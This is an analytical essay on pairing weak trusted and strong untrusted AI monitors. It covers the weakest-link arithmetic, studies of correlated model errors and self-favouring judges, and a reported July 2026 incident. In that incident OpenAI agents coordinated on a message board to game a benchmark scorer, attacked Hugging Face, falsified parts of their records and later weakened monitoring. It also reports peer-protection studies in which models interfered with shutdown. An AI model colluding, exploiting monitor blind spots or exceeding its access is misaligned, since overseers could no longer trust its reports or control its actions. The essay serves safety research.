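# Attacks on the weakest link in combined AI monitoring, and what tests must allow for

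## Why weak and strong AI monitors are combined

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads the record of what another AI system, the monitored model, has done and rates how suspicious it looks. Developers mostly use monitors on agents, which are language-model programs that write code, run commands and send messages with little supervision. A large company's agents take far more actions than its staff could read, so the monitor reads them and passes the suspicious ones to a person.

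OpenAI's monitor covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI employee. The monitor checks actions after the agent has taken them. It receives everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and the more severe cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

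Two figures describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. A monitor usually gives a score, and its developers choose the threshold at which it raises a flag. If they lower the threshold, both rates rise. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), for instance, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had each monitor give a number between 0 and 1 and set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs.

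How low the threshold can go depends on the audit budget, the usually tiny share of actions that people can review. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, researchers at Anthropic review by hand the about 50 cases a week that remain after a second stage of software has filtered out false positives.

### What a weak monitor misses

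A trusted monitor is an AI model that its developers judge too weak to scheme, which means pursuing its own aims while pretending to cooperate. Developers trust its honesty rather than its skill. To cover for another model, a monitor would have to recognise the harm, work out that staying silent served some purpose, and behave well whenever it was tested. A weak enough model cannot do all of that, and developers can establish what a model is unable to do more easily than what a strong model is aiming at.

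Size alone does not determine whether a model qualifies. A reader of the OpenAI post pointed out that small models are often distilled from large ones, meaning they are trained on the large models' outputs, and may have picked up the same faults.

The weakness that makes the monitor trustworthy also makes it miss things. METR gave agents a main task and an unrelated second one, and showed the monitors only the main task and the record of what the agent did. In one run, the agent downloaded and ran a program that looks for security holes in Linux computers, and GPT-4 Turbo, one of the weaker monitors, put the probability of any unrelated activity at zero. GPT-4o detected the same program in a run but treated it as a plausible part of the main task. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, caught nearly every successful run of this kind, though it too sometimes accepted odd actions that METR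 thought a person would have questioned.

Across all pairings, more capable monitors caught agents more often, and more capable agents evaded monitors more often. When the monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, METR found that the outcome correlated with the ratio between the two models' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time). If that relation holds, an unchanged trusted monitor becomes less effective each time developers upgrade the model it watches. The evidence is early. METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks, and did little to improve the performance of either the agents or the monitors. Most agents also acted quite conspicuously, so a more skilful agent would probably have evaded the monitors more often.

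### Why a strong monitor may not report

An untrusted monitor is a stronger AI model, often a copy of the monitored one, that may not be honest. It can follow work that a weak model cannot, but it may also collude, which means deliberately failing to report what it has recognised as harmful. *Untrusted monitoring*, on the Alignment Forum, warns that two instances of one model are likely to scheme together if they scheme at all.

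Readers of the OpenAI post immediately asked why the latest model would report itself if it started to scheme. The reply from OpenAI's side conceded the concern but defended using the latest model as a monitor. It said that the misbehaviour OpenAI mainly sees is an obsession with finishing the task, or with seeming to finish it, and that the most powerful models are best at catching this. It added that OpenAI checks every trajectory (the full record of an agent's run) several times with different monitors, including older models.

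The disagreement depends on which kind of misbehaviour one has in mind. A second copy of an agent has no obvious reason to keep quiet when the agent cuts corners to please its user, but it does have a reason when the agent has hidden aims that the copy shares.

OpenAI's record so far does not show which of the two pictures is right. IT Brief Australia reported that the company ran its monitor for five months over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, and that about 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate internal tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. Either nothing of the sort happened, or the monitor missed it. The monitor did flag everything that employees had reported on their own, but one reader of OpenAI's post objected that employees mostly catch what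 is easy to catch. The older models that run alongside the monitor offer some reassurance about crude scheming, but less about subtle scheming.

None of this is direct evidence of a monitor colluding in real use. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found related behavior: every model evaluated, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, took steps to protect another model without being given that goal. These steps included making deliberate errors and interfering with shutdown. This is not the same as a monitor withholding a report, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

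A monitor can also be lenient towards an action without intending to be. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate actions for risk or correctness, either in a fresh context or as a follow-up to the model's own work. The models rated the same action more favourably when the layout of the conversation implied that they had taken it. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. In a test of code correctness, the chance that a monitor ranked a working patch above a broken one fell from 99% to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response.

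Merely telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by giving the monitor the action in a new conversation. Deliberate collusion is harder to prevent. The study also found that the bias was strongest on actions the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent on ready-made examples from elsewhere. Developers usually test monitors on ready-made examples, so they can overestimate how well a monitor will resist either bias or collusion in deployment.

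### A worked example

Combined monitoring uses a weak, trusted monitor and a strong, untrusted one on the same actions. The hope is that the strong monitor provides skill and the weak one provides a minimum level of honesty. A formula called the fusion rule turns their two reports into one decision. Running two monitors is already ordinary practice at Anthropic, where, according to rud.is, an older model, Opus 4.6, and a newer one, Opus 4.8, each read part of the company's internal traffic. This isn't strictly combined monitoring, because the account doesn't describe either model as too weak to scheme.

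Suppose that the trusted monitor catches 40% of harmful actions and the untrusted monitor, when it is honest, catches 90%. The fusion rule is that a flag from either one is enough. Of 100 harmful actions, the trusted monitor catches 40 and misses 60. If the two monitors' misses are independent, the untrusted monitor catches nine-tenths of those 60, which is 54, and six get through. In general form:

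1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.90) = 1 − 0.06 = 0.94

The pair catches 94%, or slightly less if the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, but never less than the 90% that the untrusted monitor catches alone. If the untrusted monitor colludes, the pair loses the 54 percentage points that monitor added and catches 40%, the same as the trusted monitor alone.

The trusted monitor's 40% catch rate is an average over different kinds of action. For example, half of the harmful actions might be of a kind it judges well, where it catches 78%, and half of a kind it hardly understands, where it catches 2%. The untrusted monitor, when honest, catches 90% of each kind.

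| Harmful actions | Pair, untrusted monitor honest | Pair, untrusted monitor colluding |
|---|---|---|
| All, on average | 94% | 40% |
| Kind the trusted monitor judges well | 97.8% | 78% |
| Kind the trusted monitor judges badly | 90.2% | 2% |

The difference between the two kinds of action matters little unless the untrusted monitor is colluding. It then determines the outcome, because a monitored model that can choose its actions will choose from the bottom row.

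This is the weakest-link argument. The weakest link of a combined monitor is the part that still works once the others have failed. Here it is the trusted monitor, on the kind of action it performs worst on. A developer who cannot rule out collusion can count on only 2%, rather than 94% or 40%. Improving the untrusted monitor would raise every figure in the middle column but none in the last.

The either-flag rule also raises more false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 5% of harmless actions, the pair flags 9.75%. In a week with 10,000 harmless actions, that is 975 false alarms, far too many for a team that can read 50 cases. The developer then has to raise the thresholds, which lowers the detection rates. Requiring both monitors to flag an action would cut the false alarms to 25, but an honest pair would then catch only 36% of harmful actions, fewer than its weaker member would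 catch alone, and a single colluding monitor could reduce that to zero. Rules that weigh one report against the other generally fall between these two.

The 94% figure also depends on both monitors reading every action. Anthropic's newer monitor, however, reads only 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If the untrusted monitor in the example read a random quarter of the actions and the trusted monitor read them all, the pair would catch 53.5%, even if both were honest.

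### Average results and worst cases

An average result is the share of harmful actions that a defence catches across a mixture of examples chosen by the testers, so it depends on that mixture. A colluding pair would score nearly 78% on a set drawn mostly from the kind of example that the trusted monitor judges well, and close to 2% on the other kind. A worst-case test uses the defence's score against the most effective attack. An average is the right figure when harm occurs more or less at random, as honest mistakes do, but not against an adaptive attacker, which knows the defence and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

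Collusion also makes averages misleading. A developer who thought it 10% likely that the untrusted monitor colludes might calculate an expected detection rate of 88.6%, but no pair in the example has that rate. If collusion is a lasting trait of the model, every copy shares it, so the pair's detection rate is either 94% or 40% for as long as the model is in use, and the developer doesn't know which. An ordinary test of the monitor's honesty might not help, because a monitor able to collude might also report faithfully whenever it thought it was being tested.

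To look for the worst case, companies use a red team, testers who play the attacker to find weaknesses. Their results give only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is. If their best attack gets past the monitors 30% of the time, a cleverer one may succeed more often. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise treats a one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. The framework's middle tier for loss of control, which the company calls exploratory, already describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought.

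The monitored model might do harm that the trusted monitor cannot judge and the untrusted one does not flag. It might do harm so rarely that tests and samples for review are unlikely to include a case. Or it might know the fusion rule and adapt its behaviour to it. Researchers have studied attacks on AI monitoring in experiments, and a METR staff member who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security found several new vulnerabilities. That result concerns one company's systems and is not specifically about combined pairs. Outside testers had wider access for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies.

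How alarming such results are depends on the test conditions. With GPT-5 as the agent, METR's monitors caught an average of 52% of successful side tasks when they could not read the agent's reasoning and 80% when they could. (METR's summary puts the gain at over 50 percentage points, which these figures do not support.) But nobody had pressed the agents to conceal their reasoning, and *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors which read reasoning do significantly better against agents that don't know they are being watched. A red team that plays an unaware agent will therefore make the monitors look better than one that plays an informed agent. A company testing a combined pair also has to decide how much to tell the red team about the fusion rule, thresholds and audit budget, and whether the untrusted monitor honestly does its best or reports what the red team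 dictates.

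## Experiments on the mistakes language models share

The 94% in the worked example holds only if the two monitors' misses are independent. Two studies from 2025 measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Both mainly used test questions with known answers, which make mistakes easy to count, rather than records of agents at work.

### How CAPA measures similarity

Two good models agree on most questions because both are usually right. If two models make mistakes independently and each answers 90% of questions correctly, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A measure of shared mistakes has to remove this chance agreement. An older measure, error consistency, does so by comparing the number of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong with the number expected by chance. But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it doesn't account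 for each model's confidence.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to correct both faults. For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions.

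The next step is to work out how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and let every question have n options. Unrelated models would spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so:

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

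A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. The maximum is 1.

Suppose that two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 80, and both put all their probability on a single option every time. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 65.3%. Now suppose that 15 of each model's 20 mistakes fall on the same questions, and that on 12 of those the models pick the same wrong option. They are then both right on 75 questions and agree on 87, which gives:

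CAPA = (0.870 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.625

If the models had picked different wrong options on all 15 questions, CAPA would be 0.28. Error consistency would be 0.69 in both cases. The distinction between matching and different wrong answers disappears for a monitor that either flags an action or doesn't, because it can miss a harmful action in only one way.

### Judges favour models like themselves

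Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges are lenient towards models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects, both with and without answer options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

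All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

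A developer therefore can't remove the leniency just by choosing a monitor that isn't a copy of the monitored model, because a model from another company may still make similar mistakes. The effect was also stronger in small judges, which are the most likely to be used as trusted monitors.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, newer monitors will share more blind spots with each other and with the models they watch.

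Their last experiment gives some reason to keep a weak model in the pair. They trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on labels produced by models of 1 to 3 billion, in 12 pairings on 15 language tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average. The small supervisors, which had already been trained on each task, scored 4.1 points above that starting average, and the larger models finished 7.4 points above it.

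Students gained more when their mistakes were less like their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. The strong model got some questions wrong even after training on the true answers, although the weak supervisor got them right. The students answered 42.2% of these correctly. So a weak model can have knowledge that a strong one lacks, and a trusted monitor might contribute some knowledge as well as honesty, particularly if its developer trains it for the job. The link between similarity and gain is only a correlation, however. A test of cause and effect would need to make a model less similar to another without changing its ability, and nobody has done that yet.

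### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure on more models. It measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. In a third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

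Shared origins explained some of the agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and in the résumé data its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Accuracy mattered more on HELM. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted model predicts about 13.5 points more agreement, six times the effect of a shared developer. Some overlaps had no visible cause. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

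### The 94% with correlated misses

In the worked example, the untrusted monitor, when honest, misses 10 of 100 harmful actions. The trusted monitor catches four of those ten if the two monitors' misses are independent, and fewer if they are positively correlated.

The phi coefficient, φ, measures correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. For this pair:

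share missed by both = 0.60 × 0.10 + φ × √(0.60 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.06 + 0.147φ

| φ | Caught by the trusted monitor, out of the 10 the other misses | Caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 94.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 92.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 91.1% |
| 0.27 | 0 | 90.0% |

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.1, which most people would consider weak, the trusted monitor loses more than a third of what it adds. At 0.27, the trusted monitor adds nothing. The correlation can't go higher than that here, because the trusted monitor misses far more actions than the other monitor, so their misses can't coincide completely.

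Even at that limit, the honest pair catches more than twice as much as a colluding pair. If the monitors' false alarms also overlap, the either-flag rule wastes slightly less of the audit budget, because two false alarms about the same action need only one review.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives an idea of how large φ can be. Nine models from seven families had to decide, among other tasks, whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

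k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind could never provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent judges. If two monitors each caught 90% of harmful actions, together they would catch 99% if their misses were independent, but 95.5% if their misses had a correlation of 0.391.

Kohli's panel decided by majority vote, which suffers more from shared errors than the either-flag rule does, because a majority outvotes a model that is alone in flagging a problem. Under the either-flag rule, that model's report still reaches a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

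### Similar models or hard questions

Models might fail together because they are alike, or because some questions are hard for any model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

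That doesn't settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers. If every model gets a question wrong for the same odd reason, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation seemed to vanish, but it returned as they added other companies' models. They left the matter open for HELM but concluded that some shared structure in the Hugging Face data is real, because the models clustered by origin rather than by the subjects they were good at.

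Kohli instead estimated difficulty from disagreement among 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, this measure of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Dividing the questions more finely by difficulty raised the share, but to no more than about a third on any dataset. The two results are compatible because a question can be easy for people and hard for all current models.

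Differences in difficulty alone can remove most of the benefit of pairing two monitors. The worked example had two kinds of harmful action, of which the trusted monitor caught 78% and 2%, while the untrusted monitor caught 90% of each. Suppose instead that the untrusted monitor is also worse at the second kind, catching 99% of the first and 81% of the second. Its average is still 90%, and within each kind the misses are still independent. But the pair now catches 99.8% of the first kind and 81.4% of the second, or 90.6% overall. Nearly all of the four-point gain is lost, even though the monitors share no quirk. Replacing one of them with a model from another family would not restore the gain unless the new model were better at the hard kind.

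Later studies disagree about how much mixing model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same family and 0.34 across families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, found no distinguishable difference between same-family and cross-family models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

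Goel, Kim and their colleagues tested models that are now about two years old or older, but the pattern persists in newer ones. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well copies of a single model could work out what their teammates had in mind. After accounting for difficulty, copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as expected, while copies of two smaller models showed no such excess. Mixing different models removed this excess but not the shared failures due to difficulty.

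### When the judge is weaker

A trusted monitor also has to judge the work of a more capable model. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check advanced mathematical proofs step by step. Errors by the weakest of three models were the easiest to find. Claude Sonnet 4, a fairly weak checker, marked nearly everything as correct and could not identify the errors in stronger models' answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o as the checker throughout and varied the model that produced the answers. Checking helped most when that model was weak or of medium strength.

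Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight would succeed against models that try to defeat it. They measured ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. When the overseen model led its overseer by 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games. The estimated rates were lower still for stronger systems. These are projections from curves fitted to simple games, and the spread between games suggests that the task matters as much as the gap in ability.

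*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) also found that the gains from checking differ greatly between tasks. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, the gains were largest in logic and mathematics. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. A weak monitor is therefore at its greatest disadvantage when seeing that an action is harmful takes specialist knowledge.

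A stronger monitor doesn't solve the problem if it belongs to the same family as the monitored model. Lu and colleagues found that as models became more accurate, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer from other families. Bias may not be the only reason. Two of the newer families already checked their own work in 96% and 73% of their answers, so remaining mistakes had often survived one check by the same model.

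### Leniency towards one's own work

Many studies report that AI judges prefer their own answers, but a judge may prefer them because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticised earlier measurements for mixing bias with real differences in quality, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing each judge's scores with reference judgments of quality.

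*Verification Mirage* (2026) avoided the problem by using only wrong answers. Six models each judged wrong answers to questions about medical images from all six, in a new conversation and without knowing which model had written them. A judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

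The conversation's layout, which caused the bias Khullar and colleagues found, was neutral here. Whatever led the model to the wrong answer probably also made that answer look right on review, and a fresh context can't correct that. The model may also favour an answer because it recognises it as its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own work more strongly when they could tell it was theirs.

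### Honest misses and deliberate silence

Apart from the oversight games, these experiments used models that had no apparent reason to hide anything. Their error rates and correlations are therefore weak evidence about a monitor that recognises harm and chooses not to report it. Such a monitor could do well on every benchmark while showing little correlation with the trusted monitor. Correlation would not expose it in use either, because if it stayed silent about every harmful action, its record would not vary and φ could not measure a correlation.

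One might try to tell whether a monitor's silence about a harmful action is deliberate by showing it the same action in a setting where it has nothing to protect. If it recognises the harm there, the silence looks deliberate. But Claude Opus 4 showed this pattern when it rated document leaks for Khullar and colleagues, who think it unlikely that the pattern has the same causes as scheming. They warn that a failure resembling collusion may not be decisive evidence of it. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

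People who write benchmarks also don't choose their questions to exploit what two particular models both overlook. A monitored model could choose its actions that way, and if it is a copy of the untrusted monitor, it can predict fairly well what that monitor would miss. An average correlation over a benchmark is then the wrong figure to plan with. In the example, the trusted monitor adds only 0.2 points to an honest pair's detection rate on the kind of action it judges badly, so even perfectly independent errors would make almost no difference there.

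## Coordination among OpenAI agents in July 2026

The models in those experiments mostly had nothing to gain from covering for one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had a reason to get past a check, and they worked together to do it, although nobody had told them to. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. A colluding monitor would also be cooperating with another AI to get past a check, so the incident is relevant to how likely collusion is.

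The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How the agents came to cooperate

From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag from a target program, using only the vulnerability named in its instructions. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

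ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents on a shared internal system. On July 8, one of them left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the system as a message board, and by July 13 the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

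Agents created boards more than once. They had used one in June, which OpenAI erased on July 6. Two new boards appeared on July 8, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

The agents also often seemed to understand messages that looked too terse to make sense on their own, perhaps because copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already share much of the context. If so, a monitor that is a copy of the model it monitors might need only a slight hint to coordinate with it.

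On July 11, hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, mostly to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

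### Why some agents gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent's run or make it fail its task. Agents volunteered anyway, or other agents recruited them, sometimes by applying considerable pressure. One volunteer still had a very large budget left when the others urged it to end its run for their benefit. It hesitated, then concluded that its prospects might already be close to zero and that sacrificing its run was rational.

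Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, either because they believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did or because they had almost used up their budgets. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment minutes before submitting its work because it thought the danger to its own result outweighed what the group would learn.

Self-interest also explains much of the attack. An AI classifier reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several tags, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. Still, the figures suggest that a shared problem mattered more than loyalty between copies. A monitor might not share that problem with the model it watches.

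### A check that did not exist

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues understand that submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of each run to confirm that the agent had used the named vulnerability. They spent days trying to defeat this second check, but OpenAI had never implemented it and the scorer only compared flags.

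The agents worried about what this imagined reviewer would see in the record of their actions but, oddly, hardly worried about their chains of thought, where many of them set out their plans in plain words.

A red team with full knowledge of the scorer would have submitted the flags and passed. This would have correctly shown that the scorer offered no protection against anyone who knew how it worked. It would probably also have overstated how soon these agents would beat the scorer, although the investigators didn't establish what most of them finally submitted. This is the usual complaint about well-informed red teams, that they find attacks a real model wouldn't know to try.

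The incident gives that complaint only limited support, because the agents' ignorance might not have lasted. They had taken their beliefs from a public paper and were running experiments to learn how the scoring worked, including whether a given agent had passed. A single report that a plain submission had succeeded could have ended the protection their ignorance provided. They also had hundreds of agents searching in parallel for days. Few human red teams have comparable resources, so telling testers the fusion rule and thresholds at the start makes up for a search they have no time to do.

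However, a red team that understood the scorer would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, as the agents did to find information they lacked. An informed attacker therefore gives the worst case for whether harmful actions can get past a check, but not necessarily for the total damage. To study the damage, a developer also needs tests in which agents know only part of the defence, or believe something false about it, and can try to find out more.

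Most of the agents also kept trying when they believed a check was strict, treating it as a larger obstacle to get around. This gives developers little reason to hope that a monitor's reputation will deter misbehaviour.

### How far to trust the account

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. They also had the messages themselves and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

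The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in computing credits supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

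The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. It left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The first omission matters most here, because one OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the investigators couldn't pursue this. Agents on the board also received requests and assignments from one another, which they may have taken for instructions. "Without being told to" therefore means only that no person told them to cooperate in this case. Training or messages from other agents may still have led them to do so.

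The sample was also limited to agents that had used the message boards or shown signs of taking part in the intrusion, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Because the 90% participation rate describes agents that had already spent hours among the others, it can't show how a typical agent would respond to an invitation.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and picked out passages for the investigators. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, so the investigation depended on an untrusted monitor.

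Sol reported a great deal of hacking, cheating and tampering, which is evidence that it wasn't covering up everything the agents did. But it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another copy of Sol review the episode, and it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem. The investigators didn't notice Sol deliberately lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it.

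Agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found obvious, small-scale trials and may have missed more skilful ones. In combined monitoring, both monitors normally read the same record, so a successful falsification would mislead an honest strong monitor as well as a weak one. The pair could then catch a smaller share of attacks than the trusted monitor usually does.

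### Would an assigned monitor have kept quiet?

None of these agents had the job of watching another, so their silence is weak evidence of how an agent assigned to report would behave. Of the few that considered alerting someone, some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no way to reach a person. Neither reason would apply to a monitor, which has both the task and a channel for reporting. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as though the group were the proper authority, and agents might still do this as monitors.

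The agents did sometimes restrain one another. One asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another, which had probably joined the attack too, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. Agents in the same group could therefore still object to each other's plans, but this objection went only to the group, and no person heard of it.

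Other features of the case may not apply to monitoring. The agents shared the goal of passing, many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards against hacking for the test. OpenAI also described the research model as highly persistent. A monitor that gains nothing from the monitored model's success might behave quite differently.

The agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about evading people. An AI monitor is an automated check, so a monitored model may treat it as another technical obstacle. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring.

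Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe an experiment closer to a monitor's work. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's answers, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information to check the answers properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way the study labelled collusive, although nobody had told them to collude. The agents put the coordination into words in only two of those rounds, so someone reading their written explanations would have found almost no sign of it.

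It is unclear whether the agents meant to collude. The study's definition of collusion requires communication and harmful action but not intent, and the agents may simply have judged badly. Rose and colleagues also cite work by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Those agents cooperated at someone else's expense, but again the case did not involve a monitor suppressing a report.

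When two copies have compatible aims and some way to signal to each other, it is hard to treat the probability that a monitor will collude as negligible, and a worst-case estimate should assume collusion. This evidence is not enough to estimate the probability itself.

### Detecting collusion from a model's activations

When agents' actions and written reasoning don't reveal collusion, a developer can look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to find a pattern in these activations. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test whether probes can detect collusion in a group of agents.

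In the training scenarios, a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half of the runs, some of the agents receive a private channel and instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option while hiding their coordination. The probe scores each agent's activations, and a formula combines these scores into one for the run, much as a fusion rule does. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of combining the scores.

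They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) later recalculated the results for the new kinds of scenario, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation.

| Test | Best method's AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|
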